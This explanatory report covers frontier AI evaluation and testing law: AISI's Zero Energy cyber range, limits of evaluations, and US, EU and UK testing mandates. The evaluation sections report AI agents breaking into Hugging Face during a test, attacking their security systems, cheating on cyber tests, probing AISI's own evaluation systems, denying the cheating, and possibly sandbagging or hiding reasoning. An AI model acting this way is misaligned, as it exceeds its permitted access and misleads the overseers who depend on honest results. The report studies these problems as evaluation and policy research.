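A model might also do harm without a malicious user. In July 2026 agents running one of OpenAI's cyber evaluations broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. OpenAI later built a test in which models faced very hard or impossible tasks and could cheat by attacking the security systems around them. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, tried this in 56% of the tests, and Astra never did. The test measures what a model is inclined to do, which is harder to establish than what it can do, because a model might behave well only if it recognised that it was being tested.

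### GPT-6.2 Astra in a simulated company network

AISI published a more demanding test of the same family of models on December 1, 2026. The test used Zero Energy, a cyber range that simulates the computer network of a fictional company doing sensitive commercial research, so that attacks on it can be tested. AISI built the range with SpecterOps, an American security company, and the NCSC helped review the design.

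Evaluators usually plant a weakness in a range for the model to find, but Zero Energy had no planted weakness. According to AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the range was meant to test whether a model could find its own way in. The models had access to the network but no password for the company's systems. AISI told them to gain administrative control of the research division's computers and gave them no further guidance.

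*GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 of its runs that finished, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Both Astra models formed hypotheses about the network, designed experiments to check them, and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its earlier ranges.

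AISI concluded that the results support OpenAI's Critical rating for both models. It tested GPT-6.2 Astra from November 10 to 13, before the release, and published its findings about two weeks after the release.

Several conditions made the models' task easier than a real attack. Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, lists them from AISI's technical report:

- AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so a member of the public using either model would not get the same results.
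- The network had automated protection on its computers, but no person or AI was watching for an attack or responding to one.
- One set of Windows security features was off because it did not work well in the simulation, and the software lacked updates from September 2026 onwards.
- A mistake in the router's settings let the models reach protected services without first breaking into the company's outer machines.

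The network was also small, with no cloud services, no real users and none of the old equipment that most companies have. Some of these differences may have helped the models, but the lack of old equipment and careless users may have hindered them, since both give attackers more weaknesses to exploit. AISI also thinks better supporting software, a larger budget or a human guide could have improved the results. It did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker.

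GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all twelve runs, which leaves little doubt that it can reliably break into Zero Energy. But all twelve runs took place on one network, so they are much weaker evidence of how many real companies it could break into. The test also does not exactly match OpenAI's threshold. The second definition of Critical requires a model to work from a general goal, while AISI gave the models a specific one, and the network had no security team, which made it easier to attack. The test is still useful because a company that had assumed only skilled human attackers could get through defences of this quality now has reason to reconsider.

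A success can also mislead evaluators if the model cheated. In AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, every model AISI checked sometimes broke the rules of its cyber tests, for instance by searching the internet for solutions. One test was impossible to solve because AISI had set it up wrongly, and the model tried to get into AISI's own evaluation systems. Models often did not admit to cheating when asked. AISI's staff read the transcripts of every evaluation it publishes, and to the best of their knowledge no cheating has inflated a published result.

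### What a reassuring result assumes

If AISI had tested only GPT-5.6 Sol, it would have recorded only failures, and a developer might have cited them as evidence that its model was safe. *Declare and Justify*, by Barnett and Thiergart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, identifies ten assumptions behind this inference. The first three in the table concern the model being evaluated, and the other seven concern predictions about later models.

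| What has to be true | Barnett and Thiergart's view of whether a developer can justify it |
|---|---|
| Evaluators have considered every relevant threat | Perhaps for misuse by people; much harder for a model acting by itself |
| A model that fails the proxy task would also fail the dangerous one | Perhaps for misuse; unclear how for a model acting by itself |
| Evaluators have drawn out enough of the model's ability | Perhaps for misuse; unclear how for a model acting by itself |
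| Evaluators have foreseen the threats from the next models | Not yet for misuse; not feasible for a model acting by itself |
| Proxy tasks measure the precursor abilities well | Much as for current models |
| Evaluators have drawn out the precursor abilities | Much as for current models |
| The dangerous ability can't appear without the precursor | Not at present |
| The gap between the two is long enough for evaluators to act | No |
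| Evaluators are tracking everything that makes models more capable | Possibly, if developers have to report honestly |
| Forecasts from the results are accurate | No track record yet |

Barnett and Thiergart made these judgements in 2024 and argued for them without running experiments. The 2026 tests provide some evidence on the most important ones.

### Missed threats and misleading proxies

Zero Energy illustrates how hard it is to foresee every threat. AISI spent five months designing, building and securing the network, with expert help. The models still found routes nobody had planned and exploited a router mistake the builders had overlooked. People who try to list every way an AI model could cause harm in the outside world know far less about that world than AISI knew about its own network.

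Evaluators can reduce the problem by testing more widely. AISI has found that a model's performance can vary greatly from one kind of cyber task to another, so a poor result on one is weak evidence that the model will do poorly on the rest. Evaluators can also set open-ended goals and watch what the model tries. Neither method can show that they have found every threat, but an incomplete list can still be useful. For misuse, Barnett and Thiergart think it may be enough for evaluators to find every route that malicious people could find, though this is difficult when those people work for a government.

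Failure at a proxy task is reassuring only if success at the proxy is necessary for success at the real task. GPT-5.6 Sol's failures in Zero Energy don't meet this condition, because an attacker doesn't need to defeat a network like that to do a lot of damage. The NCSC says that none of the weaknesses in the AI-assisted attacks it has seen since September are new, and that organisations which neglect basic precautions now have less room for error. A model that can't get into Zero Energy may still be very useful to someone attacking those organisations.

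A hard proxy can therefore confirm a severe ability, but a model that fails it may still have a lesser one, so evaluators also need easier tests. AISI's include The Last Ones, an earlier range that simulates an attack on a small, weakly defended company. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete it, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026).

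### How hard the evaluators tried

Even a well-chosen task will produce false reassurance if evaluators don't draw out the model's full abilities. The consultancy Booz Allen scored 18 models on their ability to attack a network. Claude Sonnet 5 came 15th with 13 points, against 80 for the leader, Claude Mythos. But adding inexpensive software to Sonnet 5 overturned the ranking, according to The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen’s own AI threat ranking*. Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) concludes that testing models in isolation "materially understates the risk". The firm works in cyber defence and has an interest in alarming its customers, but its ranking is a fair example of the problem.

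Two outside tests of GPT-6 Astra also reached different conclusions. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, found that the model could consistently exploit serious flaws in a range of targets but did not successfully attack fully hardened ones. AISI then reported that the same model had broken into a hardened network in every completed run. The targets were different, and Irregular may have set a higher standard for "fully hardened", so both results could be correct. But a regulator who had read only Irregular's report would have seen less cause for concern.

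For misuse, evaluators can compensate by giving themselves advantages that attackers lack. They can use a version of the model without safeguards and train it further on the task, while the public gets only the monitored product. If the evaluators still fail, most attackers probably will too. This inference is much weaker when a developer publishes the weights or fails to protect them, because attackers then have the same access and unlimited time. It fails for a model that might act by itself, because evaluators then have to find the limit of its ability and can't know that they have reached it.

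Strong elicitation carries its own risk. AISI gave agents internet access in some cyber tests because real attackers have it, and in a small number of runs the agents acted against real people. AISI then paused its most dangerous tests, restricted internet access and began monitoring runs as they happened (AISI, *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities*, 2026). Such restrictions make testing safer, but they may hide part of what a model could do with an attacker's full set of tools.

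### Models that recognise tests

All of this assumes that the model is trying to do well on the tests. O'Brien's *Evaluation Awareness* explains that a model that detects a test could mislead evaluators by underperforming on purpose (called sandbagging) or by behaving more safely than it does in ordinary use. Sandbagging would make tests of what the model can do unreliable, and unusually safe behavior would do the same to tests of what it tends to do.

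Models can often tell tests from real use. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) gave 12 models 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked which were which. The models' AUC scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, where guessing gets 0.5, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google scored higher than that company's older ones. The models were asked directly, so the scores show that they can recognise a test, but not how often they think about it unprompted or act on it.

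The evidence is mixed on whether models behave differently when they recognise a test. In *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (2025), Hobbhahn, whose organisation Apollo Research tests models for deception, says that a model did more covert harm when researchers suppressed its awareness of being tested, and less when they added awareness. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites research by Knecht and colleagues in which models that said they were in a test behaved much as they otherwise would. Both findings can be true, because a model may recognise a test without saying so, and studies that rely on what models say would then count some aware models as unaware.

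When a model might recognise that it is being tested, evaluators can make the tests look more like ordinary use, and *EvalDetectBench* lets them check which of their tests are easiest to spot. If they have access to the model's internals, they can also alter the internal activity that goes with recognising a test and see whether the model's behaviour changes. They can also decline to give a verdict, as one outside evaluator did after a model appeared to recognise an alignment assessment.

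Many evaluators also read the reasoning a model writes as it works, hoping to catch a plan to underperform. This method is becoming less dependable. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra is less likely than its predecessor to include incriminating information in its reasoning, and that it could underperform in evaluations without detection when OpenAI instructed it to. OpenAI did not report that Astra does this uninstructed, but if Astra did, evaluators might not be able to tell from its reasoning.

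When a model passes a test of ability, it matters much less whether it recognised the test. GPT-6.2 Astra may well have known that Zero Energy was a simulation, but it still had to break in. Recognition is mainly a reason to doubt a model's failures, and its good behaviour in tests such as the one OpenAI built after the Hugging Face attack.

### Whether the warning comes in time

Barnett and Thiergart thought nobody could justify assuming that a precursor would appear long enough before the dangerous ability. OpenAI's two thresholds now give a rough measure of one such gap. In February 2026 OpenAI released the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity, and about six months later, on August 7, it could no longer rule out Critical. AISI needed almost as long, five months, to build a single range. Henry de Zoete, AISI's chief executive, wrote that the institute had expected Zero Energy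 "to hold for a lot longer".

Six months gave OpenAI time to delay Astra's release and strengthen its safeguards, but not to have everything ready beforehand. When OpenAI realised that Astra might be Critical, staff were already using the model in ways that did not meet the new security rules. One gap at one company is also too little evidence to predict how long the next will be, or whether biology will follow the same pattern as hacking.

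Barnett and Thiergart want the law to require developers to publish their assumptions, except where this would help an attacker, and to defend them to outside experts. If the experts found the justification inadequate, development would have to stop. Applied strictly, this rule would probably halt frontier development at once, since they say nobody can yet justify several of the ten assumptions. Some supporters of testing would welcome that, but a government that wants evaluations so that development can continue safely could not adopt the rule as it stands.

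It could still require the disclosure without the automatic halt. Barnett and Thiergart accept that evaluations are worth running even when the assumptions behind them are weak, and object only to using the results as proof of safety. A developer could then report that its model had failed at Zero Energy, but would also have to explain why the model could not do serious damage somewhere less well defended.

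## What the two kinds of mandate require in law

In October 2023 the United States began requiring developers to disclose their test results, but let them keep building their models. President Joe Biden's Executive Order 14110, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), applied to "dual-use foundation models", meaning general-purpose models capable enough to threaten national security or public health. Until officials settled the technical definition, the duty covered any model trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, which was more than had been used to train any model publicly known at the time. The threshold was a thousand times lower for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA.

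The developer of such a model had to give the government its red-teaming results and describe what it had done to make the model safer. The order named several dangers, including help with biological weapons and with finding and exploiting software flaws. The law firm Linklaters describes these duties as a testing and reporting requirement, but the reporting part was stronger. The order set no pass mark and gave officials no power to stop a release.

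The same order led to a mandate for domain validation. It told the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees federal agencies' spending and management, to write rules for the government's own use of AI. OMB issued them in March 2024 as memo M-24-10. Agencies had to test any AI that could affect people's rights or safety, in conditions as close as possible to those of its intended use. They were supposed to use the AI only if the results showed that it would bring the expected benefits and that its risks were under control.

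President Donald Trump rescinded Biden's order in January 2025, according to the Government Accountability Office's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The Commerce Department had proposed a rule requiring developers to report every quarter but had not finalized it, so the duty on developers lapsed. In April 2025, OMB replaced M-24-10, its memo setting rules for agencies, with M-25-21, which kept many of the same requirements.

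One reason for the difference is that a 2020 law required OMB to issue guidance on agencies' use of AI. The new administration could rewrite the memo but still had to have one. Congress had passed no such law about testing frontier models, so the mandate to test them depended on who was president.

### What federal agencies have to test

M-25-21, the Office of Management and Budget's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), applies its testing rules to "high-impact" AI. AI is high-impact if its output is a principal basis for a decision or action that significantly affects people's rights, safety, or access to things like housing, credit and government services. Having a person check the output doesn't exempt it.

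OMB lists uses that it presumes are high-impact, including diagnosing patients, identifying criminal suspects, detecting benefit fraud and allocating care under public insurance. The systems that went wrong in Michigan and Idaho were of the last two kinds, but they belonged to states, and the memo binds only federal agencies. The memo's definition of AI also excludes software that follows only rules written by people, so it wouldn't cover some simple benefit formulas even if a federal agency used them.

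Before using high-impact AI, an agency must test it in a way that reflects the results it expects in the real world. If the agency can't see a vendor's model or data, it can query the product and study the answers. It can also give the vendor test data and ask for the results, but it then has to trust the vendor to run the test properly.

The agency must also write an impact assessment that states what the AI is for, what benefit it should bring compared with the existing process, and whom it might harm. Someone in the agency who did not help develop the AI reviews the assessment for gaps but doesn't have to repeat the test. An official signs to accept the risk. Once the AI is in use, the agency must monitor it, train the staff who operate it, and, where appropriate, give people a human review of decisions that go against them.

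OMB doesn't set a minimum accuracy or require a prospective trial. An agency could probably comply with a test on old records, the kind of test that made the first version of Epic's sepsis software look better than it was. OMB also no longer requires agencies to show that the AI would achieve its benefits, as M-24-10 did, but only to identify the benefits they expect.

An agency can avoid the requirements in two ways. Small, short pilot programmes are exempt if the agency's chief AI officer approves them, though the agency should still follow the rules where practicable. The chief AI officer can also waive a requirement that would increase risk overall or seriously impede critical work. The agency has to report each waiver to OMB and publish a summary. But the chief AI officer's duties also include promoting the use of AI, which gives the officer a reason to want a product in use when deciding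 whether the agency can skip a test.

### The April 2026 deadline

OMB gave agencies until April 3, 2026, to put these practices in place for high-impact AI or stop using it. For FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*, reporters asked 28 agencies about their progress.

Among the agencies whose records FedScoop describes, the Department of Veterans Affairs had the most work to do, with 90 high-impact uses in operation, including software that helps doctors review colonoscopies and breast exams. It filled in all nine compliance entries for them, and moved four other uses back to the stage before deployment or retired them. The Department of Labor said it had paused or ended every use that fell short. This suggests the mandate had some effect, although a completed entry shows only that the agency recorded a test, not how good the test was.

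Other agencies had not finished meeting the requirements. NASA told FedScoop that its one high-impact use had proper safeguards, but its inventory showed that the independent review was incomplete. The State Department had two high-impact uses with no information about how people could appeal. The Environmental Protection Agency had one high-impact use in operation that did not yet meet all the requirements.

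Some agencies reduced the number of uses they had to test by reclassifying some of them. In April, the Department of Energy reclassified two Microsoft Copilot products at Oak Ridge National Laboratory from high-impact to not high-impact, which exempted them from the testing requirement. The Environmental Protection Agency did the same with a records management system. These changes may be correct, because an office assistant is often not a principal basis for any decision. But agencies classify their own software, and an agency that is short of time has an incentive to decide that its software is not high-impact.

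The departments of Transportation, Commerce, Justice, Homeland Security, and Health and Human Services neither answered FedScoop nor posted updated inventories. Homeland Security was using Mobile Fortify, an app that lets agents photograph people and identify them by facial recognition. The Las Vegas police's trouble with unsuitable photographs shows why somebody should test an app like this on pictures taken in the street. Homeland Security may have run such tests without publishing anything, and a partial government shutdown had limited its work for more than 50 days. Darrell West of the Brookings Institution told FedScoop that the shutdown was no excuse, since agencies had known the deadline for a year.

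Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a campaign group, pointed out that agencies really had two years, because so much of the new memo came from the old one. They may have been slow partly because little happens to an agency that misses the deadline. The memo requires the agency to stop using the AI but includes no fine. It also creates no rights for the public, so someone harmed by an untested system could not sue for a breach of the memo.

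### The voluntary review of frontier models

The Trump administration returned to testing frontier models on June 2, 2026, with Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) calls it the administration's first direct involvement in evaluating frontier models before release. The order is mainly about cybersecurity, whereas Biden's order covered several kinds of catastrophe.

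Under President Trump's voluntary AI order, a participating developer gives the government access to a "covered frontier model" up to 30 days before wider release, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump signs AI order creating voluntary system for early government access* (2026). The National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers electronic intelligence and protects government networks, runs classified benchmarks. Developers can also give "trusted partners" early access, and the order aims to have the government, developers and operators of critical infrastructure find and repair software flaws together. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) notes that the order expressly disclaims any intention to create compulsory licences or permits.

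The order gave officials 60 days to work out the details. They finished on time, but the White House would not disclose what the framework contained or when companies would use it, according to *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026). The benchmarks and the thresholds for covered models are classified. The White House did not publish the framework itself, although it is not classified. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had seen a draft. An official confirmed to CBS News that the framework was final but gave no details (CBS News, *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*).

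There are good reasons to keep some of this secret. Developers could train their models on a published benchmark, and criminals could use a detailed account of which defences a model can break. But developers may also learn little about how their own models did. Wilson Sonsini (2026), a law firm that advises technology companies, points out that officials will share results with developers only "as appropriate". A developer that doesn't know how its model failed will find it hard to fix the problem. The firm also notes that developers have limited means of challenging a decision that their model is covered.

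| | AI used by federal agencies (M-25-21) | Frontier models (Executive Order 14409) |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | The AI's output is a principal basis for a decision with a significant effect on rights or safety | The model meets a classified threshold and its developer agrees to take part |
| Tester | The agency that will use the AI, with a reviewer from the same agency | The government, using benchmarks run by the NSA |
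| Content | How the AI is expected to perform in its real use | Mainly what the model can do in cybersecurity |
| Publicity | Agencies publish a yearly inventory and summaries of waivers | Benchmarks and thresholds are classified, and the framework was unpublished when officials finished it in August 2026 |
| Penalty | The agency must stop using AI that doesn't comply | None for a developer that declines to take part |

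Agencies must follow their testing rules, but the agency that wants to use a product also decides whether its own testing was good enough. In the frontier review, a separate organisation with secret information about attackers does the testing, but a developer that expects a bad result can decline to take part.

The companies later agreed to a broader set of voluntary checks. On September 29, 2026, Trump and the leaders of several AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, signed an accord on internal controls. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) report in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that each company will have an independent external auditor assess whether its controls work, and a committee of its board will review the findings. Trump called the accord "morally binding", which means a company can abandon it without breaking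 the law. The signatories wrote that it might make sense to turn these steps into law over time.

### State laws

California, New York and Illinois already have laws on frontier models. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes them as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. Under all three laws, each developer writes its own safety framework, which sets out how it will test for catastrophic risks and what it will do about them.

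California's law, SB 53, came first, in 2025. It applies most strictly to companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and earn over $500 million a year. They must publish a framework explaining how they assess whether a model could contribute to a catastrophe. The law defines a catastrophe as a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. Before releasing a new frontier model, these companies must also publish summaries of their assessments and describe the extent to which outside evaluators took part. The state can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

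*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, explains that the law relies on companies to design their own practices and disclose the evidence because they have much of the technical expertise. Public bodies can then check what the companies say. This approach avoids a fixed list of tests that would soon be out of date. But SB 53 sets no minimum standard for the tests. Although California can penalise a company for breaking its own framework, a company that promises only easy tests in its framework can comply by running them.

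New York's RAISE Act similarly requires a developer to describe how it uses outside assessors but doesn't require it to use any, as *Solving The RAISE Act Like a (fictional) New York Detective* points out. Legislators first passed a version that required audits, then dropped the requirement after months of negotiation in which the industry had a lot of influence, according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work*.

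Illinois kept its audit requirement, so developers there must have an independent auditor confirm that they comply with their own frameworks. Technology trade groups objected that there were no certified auditors, agreed methods or accepted safety standards for such work, while OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the bill. The auditor checks the company's conduct against its framework and doesn't have to test the model. An auditor should therefore find out if a developer skipped a test it had promised to run, but may not learn whether the test was any good.

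The Massachusetts Senate has voted for a proposal that goes further. It would require developers of the most capable models to hire independent evaluators to test the models themselves for catastrophic risk every four months. Whether that is often enough depends on how quickly the models change. The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill* reports that Anthropic disagrees with Google and OpenAI about the proposal.

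The proposal may not become law. It is one section of a large bill on economic development, and the version the state's House of Representatives passed contains no rules on frontier AI. Mendelsohn (2026) reports in *Massachusetts might become the first US state to require independent AI evals* that negotiators from the two chambers have had the bill since July 30 and were still talking in early December. If they don't agree by the end of the session on January 5, 2027, the bill will lapse.

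*Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) that runs to June 2026, found that the most demanding state bills failed, while more modest ones that copied what companies already did became law. So far, the main effect of the state laws is to make it illegal for a company to drop safety practices it has promised to follow. That helps when companies are competing to release models quickly, but it is much weaker than Marcus's proposal that outside experts evaluate a system before its developer can release it widely.

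### Proposals in Congress

A bill under negotiation in the US Senate would go further than any of these state laws. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) summarises a Reuters report based on people close to the talks. Developers of the most advanced models would have a duty of care, meaning they would have to aim to prevent catastrophic risks when designing their products. The government could block the release of a model it judged unsafe, and the developer could challenge the decision in federal court.

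The negotiators disagreed about who would run the safety tests. Amy Klobuchar, the senior Democrat in the talks, said any agreement must require developers to work with government experts to verify and test their models. The bill would also override state AI laws. If it left testing to the companies, it might replace Illinois's compulsory audits with something weaker, even though it gave the federal government a new power to block releases.

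Nobody had published a bill text by mid-September, and by September 29 the bipartisan Senate talks had stalled (Everett and Gold, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, 2026). It was then unclear whether senators could even introduce a bill before the November elections. In October Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, published her own principles for a law, including a federal role in testing (Roll Call, *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework*, 2026).

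The Senate talks were about catastrophic risks, and Ted Cruz, the Republican who chairs the Commerce Committee, has said he aims to address biological and nuclear threats. Legislation with that aim would create no new duty for a private company to test the AI it uses to screen job applicants. American law requires evidence about some private products, such as medical devices under FDA rules, but M-25-21 has no general equivalent outside the federal government.

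### The European Union's two tracks

The European Union put both mandates into one law, the AI Act of 2024. One set of rules covers high-risk AI systems, which the Act defines mainly by their use. The listed uses include hiring, credit scoring and deciding who receives public benefits. They also include emergency triage, so the rules would cover the hospital's system.

The company that sells such a system must test it before putting it on the market. It must choose in advance measures and thresholds that suit the system's intended use, which is also the first step in a prospective trial, but the Act doesn't require it to then observe new patients. For most uses on the list, the company certifies its own compliance. Outside bodies check some systems that identify people by their faces or other physical features, and products such as medical devices that already needed outside approval. After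 the sale, the company must collect and study information about how the system performs.

The other track covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which are roughly the frontier models. The Act presumes a model is in this class if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the threshold in Biden's order. The developer must evaluate the model with up-to-date methods, including red-teaming, and assess and reduce the risks it finds. The developer doesn't need permission to release the model, but the European Commission, the EU's executive, can conduct its own evaluation and order the developer to restrict or withdraw the model.

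Companies can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, for breaking the main rules on either track. A model developer and a company that builds a triage product on its model each have something to test, so neither can rely only on the other's results. The Act still leaves a lot to their judgement. The triage company sets its own thresholds, and it may accept an error rate that the hospital would not.

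The duties on general-purpose models took effect in August 2025. The Commission's power to enforce them was due to begin in August 2026, as were the duties for the listed high-risk uses. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the high-risk duties to as late as December 2027, partly because the technical standards for showing compliance were not ready. Whether the seller of a triage system already has to comply depends on whether that postponement was adopted.

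### Britain's refusal

Britain's AISI is one of the most experienced government testing teams, but developers have no legal duty to submit their models to it. On December 6, 2026, the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected calls to make independent testing before release compulsory. EconoTimes' *Reynolds Says Britain Relies on Sector-Based AI Oversight* (2026) reports that he prefers to rely on sector regulators. Those regulators are better placed to judge whether a product works in a hospital or a bank than to find out whether the underlying model could help someone build a weapon.

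Reynolds mainly argued that Britain depends on models from abroad and could lose access to them if it imposed rules on its own (Business Quarter, *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing*, 2026). This is a real risk for a medium-sized market. The EU requires developers to evaluate their most capable models, but a company that left the EU would lose far more customers than one that left Britain. A British law that accepted evaluations done for the EU would add less to a developer's costs, though it would also give AISI less control over the tests.

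A committee of MPs had reached a different view three weeks earlier. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists gaps in British law, including the lack of independent verification of companies' safety claims, evidence of safety before release, and a statutory power to access models.

Voluntary access can also depend on a foreign government. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026), citing the Telegraph, reports that the Trump administration asked American developers not to share new models with AISI before release and dropped the request in October 2026. AISI began testing GPT-6.2 Astra before its release about a month later. If the request had still been in force and OpenAI had followed it, British officials would have had no legal power to obtain the model.

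## Can a model with no fixed use be validated?

Laws that require testing of everyday AI, such as the EU's high-risk rules, usually start from an intended use. A general-purpose model has no such use, because its developer sells it for drafting emails, fixing code, explaining blood tests and anything else customers think of. A regulator who wants proof that it works must first decide what it is supposed to do. Several critics conclude that nobody can validate such a model, only the specific products that companies build on it. If they are right, the validity of dangerous-capability evaluations is also in doubt, because they test a model before anyone has decided what it is for.

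### How American law establishes an intended use

Under American medical device law, a product's intended use decides whether the FDA regulates it and how much evidence its maker needs. Broadly, a product is a device if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent disease. A wristband that a company sells to detect an irregular heartbeat is a device, but one it sells to count steps is not.

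A company can't settle a product's intended use just by choosing what to print on the box. The federal rule, eCFR's *Meaning of intended uses*, defines it as the "objective intent" of the people legally responsible for the labelling. Officials can infer this intent from what those people say, how they designed the product and how they distribute it. The law firm Sidley's *Five Ways FDA's New Final Rule on Intended Use Could Affect Consumer Products* (2021) lists more specific evidence, including directions to sales staff, internal documents, a product's well-known uses and abuses, and claims the company never made public.

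The intended use then determines what the maker has to prove. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* explains that the 510(k) route requires substantial equivalence in intended use as well as in technology and test performance. A device with a new intended use can't take this route, and its maker usually has to submit more evidence. Companies therefore have good reason to make narrow claims.

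UpDoc, a diabetes app that the FDA cleared in December 2025, has a very narrow intended use. According to FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary*, it gives insulin instructions to adults with type 2 diabetes, following a treatment plan that their healthcare provider has set. Patients talk to a language model, but a fixed algorithm calculates the dose, as Steptoe's *The FDA Cleared Its First Patient-Facing LLM* explains. The FDA put the app in the same category as drug dose calculators. A tester knows who will use UpDoc and what it should tell them, and can check each instruction against the plan.

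UpDoc's makers call it the first FDA-cleared medical software with patient-facing language models. Yet a US health department spokesperson told MedTech Dive in September 2026 that the FDA had not authorised any device that uses generative AI. Officials may have excluded UpDoc because its language model doesn't choose the dose.

Doctors may use a device for a purpose the FDA hasn't cleared, which is called off-label use. According to the lawyer Minsk (2021), the FDA says that a company's knowledge of off-label use by healthcare providers is not enough by itself to establish a new intended use, though it can count alongside other evidence. But if the evidence shows that the company itself intends a use other than the one the FDA cleared, the product can become misbranded, and the company can face civil or criminal penalties (The National Law Review).

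### Chatbots that make no medical claim

The same doctrine keeps general chatbots outside the FDA's control. A lawyer quoted in Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Poses New Regulatory Questions for FDA, Medical Industry* doesn't expect the FDA to ever regulate ChatGPT itself, because it isn't intended for medical use. He thinks the FDA would oversee a similar product if a company sold it to clinicians for diagnosis or treatment.

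Some companies make products much closer to medicine and still avoid the FDA. An opinion article in *Reason*, a libertarian magazine, argues that mental health chatbots aren't devices because they offer general coping skills and don't claim to treat a particular condition. Tobey and colleagues think some companies are probably avoiding review by describing their products as wellness tools. Suzanne Levy Friedman, a lawyer, told MedTech Dive that most generative AI tools on the market are "dancing around the FDA-regulated space".

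As a result, a company may have less to prove if it says its product can help with almost anything than if it states a specific use. UpDoc's makers needed clearance before their app could pass on instructions from a doctor's plan to patients with diabetes. The same patients can ask a general chatbot how much insulin to take, without a plan or a doctor, and its developer has not had to show the FDA that the answer is safe.

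The FDA could argue that a chatbot's intended use is broader than its developer admits. The rule lets officials consider a product's design, and developers almost certainly know how people use their chatbots. In a study that MedTech Dive cites, nearly a quarter of people who used language models said they had used one for mental health. The FDA's position on off-label use would make the argument harder, but that position concerns choices by healthcare providers, who can judge a device's advice better than most patients can. MedTech Dive reports that commercial chatbots are outside the FDA's purview for now.

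### What the FDA is considering

In August 2026 the FDA published *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper that says it is not guidance and doesn't change policy. It also leaves open whether the FDA would need new legal powers to do what the paper describes.

The FDA would test the finished product as patients or clinicians will use it, "and not the foundation model standing alone", according to Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026). A foundation model is, roughly, a general-purpose model. The amount of evidence required would depend on how independently the product acts and how much harm a wrong answer could do. A product that suggests hydrocortisone cream for poison ivy has little independence and could do little harm. Advising someone with chest pain whether to go to hospital is much riskier,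 even though the product only gives information. A company couldn't lower that risk rating by adding "talk to your doctor".

The FDA also accepts that its usual methods may not work. Developers traditionally test software on a representative sample of inputs and outputs, but generative AI may have too many of both, according to the FDA paper quoted in RAPS's *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices*. The FDA's alternative is to assess devices the way medicine assesses doctors. No examination can cover every patient a doctor will meet, so doctors are tested on a range of skills and then supervised at work. A device would face benchmarks on skills such as clinical knowledge, recognising emergencies and admitting uncertainty. Depending on the risk, its maker might then have to run it on past cases, run it silently in a hospital, or carry out a prospective study.

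One of the proposed benchmarks measures whether a device stays within its scope. Testers would try to push it outside its purpose with manipulative requests or long conversations that gradually change the subject. A device that refused too many proper requests would also fail. The benchmark addresses a concern FDA advisers raised in November 2025, when they warned about people using such devices beyond their intended use and validated settings (Mondaq).

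These proposals could make it practical to validate a medical product built on a general-purpose model. But the maker still has to give the product a purpose, because testers can't check whether a chatbot stays within its scope if it is supposed to discuss everything. Choosing a pass mark is also difficult. One option in the paper is to compare the device with a typical clinician doing the same task (Digital Health Insights). Lenz (2026) objects in *Regulating a Moving Target* that the paper doesn't explain how companies should write the design requirements their pass marks would be based on, and thinks this question should come before the choice of tests.

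The paper also doesn't say which generative AI functions count as devices. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) warns that formal policy could be months or years away. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) asks the FDA not to apply the framework to tools that don't meet the legal definition of a device. By November the FDA had received more than 500 comments, with widely varying advice (RAPS's *GenAI*).

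### The critics' case against testing a general model

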